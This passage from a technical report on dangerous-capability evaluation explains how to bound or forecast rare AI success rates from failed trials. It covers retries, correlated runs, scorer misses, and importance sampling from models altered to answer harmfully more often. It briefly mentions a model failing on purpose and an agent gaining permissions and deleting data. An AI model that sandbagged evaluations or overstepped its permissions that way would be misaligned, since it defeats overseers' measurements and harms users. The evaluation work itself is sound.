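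In other cases the attacker can retry but cannot reliably tell which attempt worked. Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters on 164 programming problems. A version of Codex solved 37.7% of them with one sample per problem. When they generated 100 samples per problem and used the problem's own tests to pick one, it solved 77.5%. When they instead picked the sample with the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5%. The gain over a single sample was about a sixth as large as with the tests.

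An imperfect check can help an attacker a great deal when the final test is slow. Suppose someone asks a model for a laboratory procedure, and 1% of its answers are correct. If they screen the answers with a check that accepts 90% of correct procedures and 10% of wrong ones, about 8% of those that pass will be correct. Asking the model more questions produces more candidates but does not raise that percentage. If each candidate then takes weeks to try in a laboratory, *k* should count laboratory trials, not questions to the model. Ten trials of screened procedures have a 58% chance of including a correct one, compared with 10% for unscreened procedures, and finding ten candidates that pass the check takes only about 93 questions.

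All these calculations assume that one attempt does not affect the next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the usual estimates are valid only if earlier attempts do not change the outside world for later ones. Testers can reset a simulated network after every trial, but a real defender may repair a weakness after a failed attack, and a real attacker may keep a password stolen in an earlier attempt.

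### How large the gap is for current agents

In two recent benchmarks, models attempted the same tasks many times. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces Thinkingbox, which has 507 simulated business tasks such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. It tested 18 models, with 20 attempts at each task. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models on 50 banking tasks, with eight attempts at each. In half of those tasks, the model also has to deal with a simulated colleague who supplies information and changes instructions.

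The table shows each model's average success rate on one attempt, the share of tasks it completed at least once, and the share it completed every time. The last two columns come from task counts. The Bank-World rows cover the 25 tasks with a simulated colleague.

| Benchmark and attempts per task | Model | One attempt | At least once | Every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinkingbox, 20 | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
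| Thinkingbox, 20 | GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Thinkingbox, 20 | Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |
| Thinkingbox, 20 | Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 7.5% |
| Bank-World, 8 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.0% | 72% | 8% |
| Bank-World, 8 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.5% | 56% | 20% |
| Bank-World, 8 | Grok 4.7 | 36.5% | 88% | 0% |
| Bank-World, 8 | Gemini 4 Argon | 36.5% | 76% | 4% |

On Thinkingbox, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 have almost the same success rate on a single attempt. Kimi K3 completed more of the 507 tasks at least once (476, compared with 360 for Astra), but Astra completed more of them on every attempt (231, compared with 68 for Kimi K3). If these tasks were attacks, Kimi K3 would be more dangerous when the attacker could retry, and Astra would be more dangerous when every attempt had to succeed. The tasks are ordinary office work, so the gap between the models could be larger or smaller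 on harmful tasks.

The counts are a safer basis for comparison than the pass^20 figures that Li and colleagues report. They say they calculate pass^20 with the shortcut that gives too high a result on average, and they report 17.6% for Kimi K3, compared with 13.4% from the counts. For Claude Opus 5, however, they report 47.5%, exactly the share of tasks that it completed every time. The counts also have a weakness, because Li and colleagues score system errors as failures, so a single technical fault can remove a task from the "every time" column.

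An average success rate is not enough to calculate either measure for a set of tasks. If Astra had a 58.3% chance of success on each task, it would complete nearly all of them at least once in 20 attempts, and would complete a given task all 20 times with a probability of about 0.002%. In fact, it completed 231 tasks in all 20 attempts and 147 in none, so retrying made a visible difference on only the other 129. Twenty failures on a task are still consistent with a success rate of up to 13.9%, so more attempts might solve some of the 147.

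Training can also raise a model's success rate on single attempts while barely changing its success rate over many attempts. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after reinforcement learning on this kind of work. Its single-attempt success rate rose from 52% to 61%, but pass@20 hardly changed. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern on mathematics questions, where reinforcement learning made small models more accurate but did not increase the share of questions they answered at least once in 256 attempts. A higher single-attempt score therefore does not necessarily mean that someone who can retry can use the model for new tasks.

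Bank-World has far fewer tasks. On the tasks with a simulated colleague, Rupawalla found the differences between models inconclusive, both in average score and in success rate on single attempts. Still, Grok 4.7 completed 22 of the 25 tasks at least once and none on all eight attempts.

The gap between what a model can do once and what it can do every time can be wide after only a few attempts. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-stage analytical work, gave the model GLM-5.3-Flash three attempts at each of 48 tasks of one type. It got 26 right at least once and 15 right every time. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an earlier example from the retail tasks in *τ-bench*, where GPT-4o succeeded on a single attempt 61% of the time but on all eight attempts only 25% of the time. The paper labels the 25% figure "pass@8", but that would mean at least one success in eight attempts, a rate that could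 not be lower than 61%.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's time horizons are another way to measure how much less a model can do when it must succeed reliably. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses more than a hundred software tasks, most of which skilled people were timed on, and normally runs a model six times on each. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from how long a task takes a person. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the predicted chance of success is 50% and 80%.

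METR's February 2026 estimates of the task length Claude Opus 4.6 could handle were 14 hours 30 minutes at a 50% success rate and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%, a difference of a factor of about 14. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its method that had affected its measurements, so these two figures are useful mainly for the size of the gap. Newer models are harder to measure because METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

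METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If the curve depends on the logarithm of task length, extending the February figures for Opus 4.6 to 99% gives an estimate of tasks that take a person about nine seconds.

Both horizons describe single attempts, and even ten attempts at a task near the 50% horizon are not almost certain to include a success. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. GPT-5 therefore solved about two thirds of these tasks at least once in METR's attempts. It is uncertain how many of the remaining third it would solve with more attempts, because six failures on a task are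 consistent with a success rate of up to 39%.

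## When do a hundred failures count as fewer than a hundred?

The bounds so far multiply the failure probabilities of separate trials, which is valid only if the trials are independent, and often they are not. On most tasks near its 50% time horizon, GPT-5 either succeeded every time or failed every time, so a second failure on such a task adds little information. Trials can also fail for a shared reason, such as a broken tool, a badly written prompt or a request that the model refuses. A hundred failures may therefore carry only as much information as thirty independent failures, or even a single one.

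### Repeated runs of the same task

Suppose testers want to know how often a model would succeed across a large family of hacking tasks. They draw ten tasks at random and run the model 30 times on each, and all 300 trials fail. If each trial had used a task drawn independently from the family, the 95% upper bound on the average success rate would be 1.0%. But the testers sampled only ten tasks, which may happen to be hard ones.

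The within-task correlation, ρ, measures how alike the runs of one task are. It is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the success rate across tasks, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variance between runs of the same task. The correlation is 0 if every task has the same success rate, and 1 if the model always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the others.

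The survey statistician Leslie Kish worked out how much information such clusters lose, and *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies the idea to AI evaluation. With *m* runs per task and a correlation of $\rho$ between runs of the same task, the design effect is $1 + (m-1)\rho$. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would carry as much information. With 30 runs per task and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.3 = 9.7, so the 300 trials carry about as much information as 31 independent ones.

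| Within-task correlation | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 3.8% |
| 0.3 | 31 | 9.2% |
| 0.7 | 14 | 19.2% |
| 1 | 10 | 25.9% |

More runs on the same ten tasks would barely help. As the number of runs per task, *m*, grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of tasks divided by ρ. With a correlation of ρ = 0.3, that limit is 33, so the bound never falls below 8.6%.

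These bounds are approximate. The design effect describes how clustering increases the variance of an average, but the chance of a record with no successes depends on exactly how success rates differ between tasks. If the model always fails on most of the tasks and solves the rest at one common rate, a correlation of 0.3 means the 300 failures give a bound of 9.5%, close to the figure in the table. If the success rates instead follow a beta distribution, a smooth curve that statisticians often use for this purpose, the same correlation gives a bound of 4.5%.

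Testers can't estimate the correlation, ρ, from a record with no successes. When every trial fails, the results don't vary between tasks or between runs, so the formula for ρ becomes zero divided by zero. Testers have to estimate ρ from other data, such as the same model's results on easier tasks or another model's results on the original tasks, and the correlation in those data may be different.

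The assumed correlation can't exceed the model's success rate on the easiest task in the family. Assuming a correlation of 0.3 therefore means assuming that the model solves some tasks at least 30% of the time, even though it failed every task the testers tried. Anyone confident that no task in the family has a success rate above 10% can use a correlation of at most 0.1.

### How alike repeated runs are in practice

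*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured the correlation on two benchmarks, with 64 runs per question. GAIA questions require reasoning and tools, and have three levels of difficulty. FRAMES questions require combining information from several documents. The table shows the results for two models with web search.

| Questions | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o correlation | GPT-5 accuracy | GPT-5 correlation |
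|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 (53) | 22.7% | 0.561 | 62.3% | 0.774 |
| GAIA level 2 (86) | 23.2% | 0.662 | 54.2% | 0.745 |
| GAIA level 3 (26) | 6.6% | 0.304 | 44.2% | 0.629 |
| FRAMES (50) | 63.5% | 0.735 | 77.3% | 0.496 |

Six other models or configurations on FRAMES had correlations between 0.617 and 0.713. Mustahsan and colleagues regard a high correlation as a good sign because it means that an agent behaves consistently. But it also makes a zero-success record less informative, because most of the repeated runs were then nearly redundant.

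The value of 0.3 in the worked example is therefore at the low end of these measurements, but it may still be reasonable for hard tasks. The lowest correlation in the table is for GPT-4o on GAIA level 3, where the model rarely succeeded, and this is the closest case to a record with no successes. However, that correlation is based on only 26 questions.

In a larger experiment, reported in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent must fix reported problems in real software projects. They used two scaffolds and two temperature settings with each model, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on every task, for 60,000 runs in all. Within a combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points in the share of tasks solved.

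Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model choose the most likely token every time, did not remove the differences. Rounding in the calculations and the way servers group requests still change the output slightly. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens about a problem in Django, a web framework. The wording then differed, and the model searched a single file in one run and a whole directory in the other. Only the run that searched the directory fixed the problem.

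A model's total score can vary little between runs even when its results on individual tasks vary a lot. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for software work, solved an average of 34.4% of the tasks with one of the scaffolds, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that in five attempts it would solve 52.9% of the tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time. The standard deviation would be about 2.1 points if every task had the same success rate, and zero if each task always had the same result. A value of 1.5 implies a correlation of roughly 0.5 between attempts at the same task, although ten runs are too few to measure it precisely.

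Different tasks can also resemble each other. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) examined benchmarks that group related questions, for example by asking several about one passage of text. On the reading benchmark DROP, the standard error was 3.05 times as large when it accounted for the groups as when it treated the questions as independent. The effective sample size shrinks with the square of that ratio, so each question counted as about a ninth of an independent one. On MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics questions in many languages, the ratio was 1.88. Ten hacking tasks that all require exploiting the same kind of software flaw would likewise count as fewer than ten independent tasks.

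Miller's corrected standard error does not help when every trial fails, because it too is zero. It is also unreliable when there are few groups. *GYROval* cites about 50 as the usual minimum. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the corrected intervals contained the true rate less often than they should have in small samples. The only method they tried that worked at every sample size was a Bayesian model in which each task has its own success rate. This is a kind of hierarchical model, explained in a later section.

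### One task, the average task and the easiest task

Whether the 300 failures need correction depends on which success rate the testers want to bound. The 9.5% bound for a single task, calculated from its 30 failures, needs no correction, because the within-task correlation comes from differences between tasks.

The average success rate over the ten tasks tested needs no correction either. For a given average, 300 failures are most likely when all ten tasks have the same success rate, so the simple formula already covers the worst case and gives a bound of 1.0%. The design effect matters when testers draw conclusions about tasks they did not run.

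An attacker who can choose a target will look for the easiest dangerous task, and a low average success rate can hide that task. Suppose the model solves 2% of the tasks in the family half the time and never solves the rest. Its average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who picks one of the easy tasks has a 50% chance of success on the first attempt. Testers who draw ten tasks at random will usually miss the easy ones, however often they repeat each task. The next table shows four ways to allocate 300 trials. The first percentage column gives the upper bound on the success rate for any single task tested if all 300 trials fail, and the second gives the bound for the family average, assuming a correlation of 0.3. The last column gives the chance of at least one success in the example above.

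| Design | Any task tested | Average over the family | Chance of finding an easy task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks, 30 runs each | 9.5% | 9.2% | 18% |
| 30 tasks, 10 runs each | 25.9% | 3.6% | 45% |
| 100 tasks, 3 runs each | 63.2% | 1.6% | 83% |
| 300 tasks, 1 run each | 95.0% | 1.0% | 95% |

The bound for any task tested also limits the highest success rate among those tasks. If one task's rate were above the bound, the chance that every attempt at that task alone would fail would be below 5%.

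More tasks tighten the bound on the average over the family, while more runs per task tighten the bound on each task. Most published advice concerns the average. Mustahsan and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of trials, testers estimate the average most precisely by using every task they have. In their example, where success rates vary a lot between tasks, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each.

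*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from measurements on 99 Python problems. Repeated runs could narrow the confidence intervals by at most 23%, and by 14% for the median model. The paper recommends two or three runs per problem to measure the correlation, and using the rest of the budget for new problems. It leaves open whether this also holds at the higher temperatures used for repeated attempts.

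That advice would be wrong for testers worried about one specific attack, who need many runs of that attack. It does help testers search for easy tasks, but no random sample can bound the success rate on the easiest task it missed. A model that fails three hundred different tasks, each tried once, could still always solve 1% of the family, which would be ten tasks in a family of a thousand. Testers could instead pick the tasks that look easiest and run those many times. Their bound would then depend on their judgement of which tasks are easy for a model, and these may differ from the tasks that are easy for people.

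### Causes that all trials share

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the test setup contains a fault that makes every trial fail. If *c* is the probability of such a fault, the probability of *n* failures is

$$c + (1-c)(1-p)^n$$

A model that would succeed half the time in a working setup then has a 10% chance of failing 300 times in a row. Another thousand failures would not lower that figure, so testers could never exclude this success rate at 95% confidence. The likelihood ratio between a model with no ability and this one also never exceeds ten, no matter how many failures testers record.

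Testers can do more by lowering *c* than by adding trials. They might run a known solution through the same tools to show that the setup allows success. An independently built second setup would also help. If each setup has a 10% chance of a fault, there is a 1% chance that both are faulty.

Poor prompts and refusals need slightly different treatment, because the bound is correct for the prompt that the testers used. If a model refuses one wording of a request 300 times, it will very probably refuse that wording again. But the 300 refusals amount to a single observation about how it responds to other wordings. To learn about those, testers should treat each prompt as a separate cluster and try many of them. (A model that fails on purpose can produce the same record, and a later section deals with that case.)

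Dependence can also pass from one trial to the next, for example if testers do not fully reset a simulated network. Reliability engineers face the mirror image of this problem when safety software passes every test. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, study it for software that protects a nuclear power plant. In their model, each result depends only on the one before it. With an AI model's successes in place of software failures, let λ be the probability that a success follows a success. The probability of *n* failed attempts is then

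$$(1-p)\left(1 - \frac{(1-\lambda)p}{1-p}\right)^{n-1}$$

When λ equals *p*, this reduces to the independent case, $(1-p)^n$. A model with a 1% success rate then has a 5% chance of failing 299 times in a row. That chance rises to 22% if λ is 0.5 and to 73% if λ is 0.9. If λ is 1, every trial repeats the result of the first, so 299 failures provide no more evidence than one.

Dependence between attempts can sometimes strengthen the evidence. If one success makes another less likely, successes are spread out, and a long run of failures is less likely than it would be if the attempts were independent. The usual bound, which assumes independence, is then too cautious. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that the effect of wrongly assuming independence depends on the nature of the dependence, the software's true reliability and the sequence of results.

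### When one hidden fact decides every attempt

Suppose that an attack works only on networks with an outdated version of some program, and that one network in ten has it. On those networks the model succeeds at every attempt, and on the others it never does. Testers who build a new network at random for each trial will measure a success rate of 10%, exactly as they would if each attempt had an independent 10% chance. For an attacker who stays on one network, the two cases are very different:

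| Result on one network | Independent attempts | Hidden fact |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success in ten attempts | 65% | 10% |
| Two successes in two attempts | 1% | 10% |
| Ten successes in ten attempts | 0.00000001% | 10% |

Assuming independence overstates what the attacker gains by retrying and greatly understates the chance of a long series of successes. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows by example that a limit on average success rates does not limit the chance of completing a series. An attack has two steps, each of which succeeds with probability *r* when the attacker starts afresh. If one hidden variable decides both, the chance of completing the attack in two attempts is *r*, rather than the $r^2$ that independence would give. A valid limit would have to hold after every possible history of earlier attempts, and this one fails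 after the first success because the next attempt is then certain to succeed.

The earlier limit of 1.7% on the chance of three successes in a row, after ten failures, is also valid only if the attempts are independent. If a hidden fact about the network determines whether all three attempts succeed or all three fail, and each test trial used a new network, the limit is 25.9%, the same as for one success. Testers could tell whether attempts on the same network are independent by making several on each network, but only if some of them succeeded.

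### Successes that the scorer misses

Some recorded failures may really be successes. If the scorer recognises only a share *s* of real successes, the model's recorded success rate is *s* times its true one. A run of failures puts a bound on the recorded rate, so testers have to divide that bound by *s*:

$$p \le \frac{1-0.05^{1/n}}{s}$$

After 299 failures, a scorer that recognises 80% of successes raises the bound from 1.0% to about 1.25%, and one that recognises half of them raises it to 2.0%. After ten failures, a scorer that recognises half of successes raises the bound from 25.9% to 51.8%. If it recognises only a quarter of successes, ten failures give no bound, because the formula's result exceeds 100%.

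Testers can estimate *s* by giving the scorer solutions they know are correct. If it accepts all 20 of them, *s* could still be as low as 86% at 95% confidence, which raises a bound of 1.0% to about 1.2%. Each bound can be wrong 5% of the time, so the combined bound is guaranteed to hold with only 90% confidence.

The division also assumes that the scorer misses successes at random. A scorer that accepts only one answer format may pass all 20 solutions written by experts and reject every correct answer from a model that uses another format. For that model *s* is zero, and the scorer is a shared fault like the broken tool.

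Technical errors can have the same effect. Mustahsan and colleagues stopped each run after 120 seconds and scored timeouts and unrecoverable errors as wrong answers, to reflect what a user would experience. For an upper bound on ability, it is safer to discard runs that broke down for reasons unrelated to the model's work. If 60 of 300 failures were of that kind, the other 240 give a bound of 1.24%, almost the same as dividing the original bound by 0.8. Timeouts are harder to discard safely, because a model that is making progress may work for longer than one that gives up. The runs that time out may then be the ones most likely to have succeeded, and the remaining failures would make the model look weaker than it is.

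## Can success rates too small to observe be estimated?

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in a million. A test of 1,000 requests has only a 0.1% chance of catching one, but a billion requests from the public would produce about a thousand. If none of the 1,000 test requests gets a dangerous answer, the upper bound on the rate is 0.3%, about 3,000 times the true rate.

A thousand failures in a row are almost equally likely whether the success rate is one in a million or one in a billion, so any estimate far below 1/*n* has to use something other than the count of successes in *n* trials. Researchers use the probabilities that a language model calculates as it writes, assumptions about how success rates vary between prompts or tasks, or both.

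### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict from a small test how risky the worst query in a much larger set will be. They start with a query's elicitation probability, the probability that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This is the success rate *p* for a single fixed prompt. Even queries that a model nearly always refuses can have a probability above zero, and a few queries with unusually high probabilities often account for much of the total risk.

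In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues measure this probability without sampling any answers. They choose one sentence that contains the harmful information and multiply the probabilities the model gives to the sentence's tokens. This takes one pass through the model and works even if the sentence would appear only once in a trillion answers.

They then turn each probability into a score:

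$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

A probability of $10^{-8}$ has a score of −2.91, $10^{-6}$ has −2.63 and 50% has 0.37. The reason for this transformation comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the one called Gumbel. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above ψ, its logarithm then falls along a straight line at high scores:

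$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

They fit this line by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. With 1,000 queries, the highest score corresponds to a share of 1/1,000 and the tenth highest to a share of 1/100. To forecast the highest score among *n* queries, they extend the line to a share of 1/*n*, which gives $\psi_n = -(\ln n + b)/a$. They then convert that score back into a probability.

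For example, suppose the line passes through a probability of $10^{-8}$ at a share of 1/100 and $10^{-6}$ at 1/1,000. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75, and the line implies that it will shrink by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in queries.

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.0001% | Test |
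| 10,000 | 0.003% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.04% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% | Forecast |

### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main tests, Jones and colleagues chose ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each one. They tried the queries on two Claude models and the base models behind them. From samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the actual value. Their baseline, which they call the log-normal method, fits a normal curve to all the scores in the sample.

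The error is the difference between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and the true value, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten. When forecasting the highest probability, the line through the ten highest scores had an average error of 1.7, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4, or a factor of about 250, for the log-normal method. The log-normal forecasts were also too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. Ordinary queries mostly determine the shape of a curve fitted to every score, and they may reveal little about the most dangerous queries.

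Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts from the ten highest scores were within a factor of ten of the truth. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average factor of at least 3,000. Their forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were better, with 86% of the misuse forecasts within a factor of ten.

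They also forecast the chance that at least one of up to 500,000 queries would produce the chosen sentence, with one answer per query. Forecasts from 1,000 queries had an average error of 1.3, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal method. This chance was sometimes high even though no single query was likely to succeed, because many small probabilities added up.

The probability of a fixed sentence leaves out answers that give the same instructions in other words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counting those that contained a key word. The average error was only 0.17, or a factor of about 1.5, but the probabilities were large enough to measure with a few hundred samples. For some substances, fewer than ten queries had produced the key word after 100 answers each, so they increased the number of answers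 to 500. If every sampled answer fails, every score is minus infinity and there is no line to fit. When testers have seen no successes, they can therefore use the method only if they have another way to measure the small probabilities of success.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. The forecast depends on only ten queries, so it can change a lot from one test set to another, and a small test set may not reach the part of the distribution where the straight line applies. They give no uncertainty range for individual forecasts. They draw the test queries and later queries from the same source, whereas a real attacker may change tactics after seeing how the model responds. Their largest extrapolation covers three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would be too expensive.

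### Why average success follows a power law

The forecasts by Jones and colleagues depend on the queries with the highest success rates, but when a model makes many attempts at a fixed set of tasks, the long-run results depend on the tasks with the lowest success rates.

If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that *k* independent attempts all fail is $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially as *k* grows. At a success rate of 10%, the chance of a hundred straight failures is 0.003%. Averaged over a benchmark, the chance that all *k* attempts fail often falls much more slowly, in proportion to a negative power of *k*. Researchers have found such power laws in mathematics, programming and attempts to get around a model's safety training.

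*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* explains the difference by the mix of tasks. After *k* attempts, a model has probably solved the tasks whose success rates are well above 1/*k*, and has probably not solved those whose rates are well below it. The average failure rate therefore depends on how many tasks have success rates close to zero. Suppose that the density of success rates near zero has the form $Cp^{b-1}$, where *C* and *b* are positive constants. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a short derivation, which approximates $(1-p)^k$ by $e^{-kp}$ and then substitutes $z = kp$:

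$$1-\text{pass@}k \approx C\int_0^\infty p^{b-1}e^{-kp}\,dp = C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$$

The gamma function Γ(*b*) is a constant, so only $k^{-b}$ changes with the number of attempts. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, *b* is 1 and the average failure rate is exactly 1/(*k* + 1), or 9.1% after ten attempts and 0.1% after a thousand. If *b* is 0.5, there are more very hard tasks, and cutting the failure rate to a tenth takes a hundred times as many attempts. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) had already derived a power law by assuming that failure rates follow a beta distribution. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* proves more generally that the average failure rate follows a power law if and only if the distribution of success rates has this form near zero.

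Other distributions give very different results. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that if tasks with success rates near zero are rare enough, the average failure rate falls faster than any power of *k*. If the model can never solve some of the tasks, the average failure rate levels off at the proportion of such tasks in the set. These cases are hard to tell apart with only ten attempts per task.

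### Predicting pass@k beyond the sample

To predict pass@k for more attempts than they have made, testers have to assume something about how success rates vary between tasks. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to predict it.

A common method plots pass@k against *k* on logarithmic scales and extends a straight line. Kazdan and colleagues point out that the plotted values all come from the same trials, so they are not independent, and that a power law may appear only at large *k*. Suppose the average failure rate after *k* attempts is $0.9/k + 0.01/k^{0.1}$. After one attempt, the first term is 90 times as large as the second. After 10,000 attempts, the second is about 44 times as large as the first. A line fitted to the first few attempts would follow $0.9/k$ and predict far too few failures at large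 *k*.

Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a beta distribution of success rates directly to the number of successes and attempts on each task. They also make each new attempt on one of the tasks with the fewest successes so far, since hard tasks determine pass@k at large *k*. They tested this on programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests by predicting pass@k up to *k* = 1,000 and comparing the predictions with records of 10,000 attempts per task. Their predictions were the closest overall, and for some models the mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'. The straight-line method often predicted success rates above 100%.

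In a simulation with 64 tasks and 256 attempts in total, Kazdan and colleagues' method predicted pass@1,000 with a mean squared error of 0.000006, or a typical error of about 0.24 percentage points. An older method, which sorts the observed success rates into bins before fitting a beta distribution, had a typical error of about 17 points with the same number of attempts spread evenly over the tasks. Both methods assume that success rates follow a beta distribution, and the simulation favoured that assumption by drawing the rates evenly between 0 and 1, which is a special case of it. Kazdan and colleagues note that if a beta distribution does not fit a real benchmark, the prediction may stay wrong however many attempts they make.

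Squared error is also a poor measure of how well a method predicts rare dangers. If the true pass@1,000 for a set of harmful tasks is 0.1%, a prediction of zero has a squared error of only 0.000001. The beta method would make this prediction if every trial on every task failed, because the best fit would put all the success rates at zero, and the predicted pass@k would then be zero for any *k*. Testers would need some successes on related tasks, or a prior assumption, to get a useful estimate.

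### Sampling from a model made more dangerous

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how often repeated sampling produces harmful answers that a single test misses. They gave five small models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get round the models' safety training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next token. When 10,000 answers were randomly sampled per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An automated judge scored the answers, and its mistakes may account for some of the increase. Even if every answer were harmless, a judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to about 63% of the requests.

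To avoid generating so many answers, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, so that it gives harmful answers more often. They then sample from the altered model and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If an answer has a probability of one in a million under the original model and one in a hundred under the altered model, each appearance counts as 0.0001 of a success. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the original model's success rate, provided that the altered model can produce every harmful answer that the original can.

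With 500 samples, this method could estimate harmful-answer rates of around one in 10,000, and it generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. Angell and colleagues checked the estimates against 10,000 ordinary answers per request, but they left out every request for which all 10,000 were harmless. The check therefore did not cover requests with no observed successes, where testers would most need an estimate.

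In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probabilities of much rarer events, which they could also determine independently. Their method adjusts the model's weights, the parameters it learned in training, instead of its activations, and penalises changes that move the model too far from the original. They tested it on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, using GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. For one kind of event, with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the computation used to adjust the weights. For GPT-2 and events rarer than $10^{-7}$, 95% of repeated estimates were on average within a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude) of the true probability.

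The adjustment needs a signal that points towards the event before it happens. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that might gain extra permissions and then delete important data. Testers could make the delete command more likely, since the agent has to issue it, and then check in which runs the agent also gained the permissions. But if the signal misses some routes to the event, the altered model may almost never take them. The estimate will then usually be too low, and testers won't be able to detect the problem from the weights of the observed runs.

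### Why long agent tasks are harder

Token probabilities are most useful when success means producing one short, known text. An agent attacking a network could succeed in many ways, and the probability of any one transcript is tiny. If a model gives every token it writes a probability of 90%, a particular 1,000-token transcript has a probability of about $10^{-46}$, even if the model succeeds every time. To calculate the success rate, testers would have to add up the probabilities of all the successful transcripts, which are too numerous to list.

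Importance sampling doesn't need the list, but it also works poorly for long answers. The weight of a run is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens. Suppose each token's ratio typically differs from 1 by about 10%, in either direction and independently of the others. The weight of a ten-token answer will then typically be within a factor of 1.4 of the middle value, but for 10,000 tokens the typical factor is about 22,000. A few runs with very large weights then dominate the average, and most samples don't include them. Attempts at The Last Ones can be much longer still, using up to 100 million tokens.

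Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that do not write out their reasoning first. They describe how to extend their method to reasoning models and longer conversations, but have not tested this. Their method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators often lack.

### Estimates from a model's internals

A related approach, low-probability estimation, estimates how often a model would produce a particular output on randomly chosen inputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied the chance that a given token would be a small model's most likely next token. It compared importance sampling, which searches for inputs that trigger the token, with activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's internal activations and estimates the rare probability from its tail. Both beat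 ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

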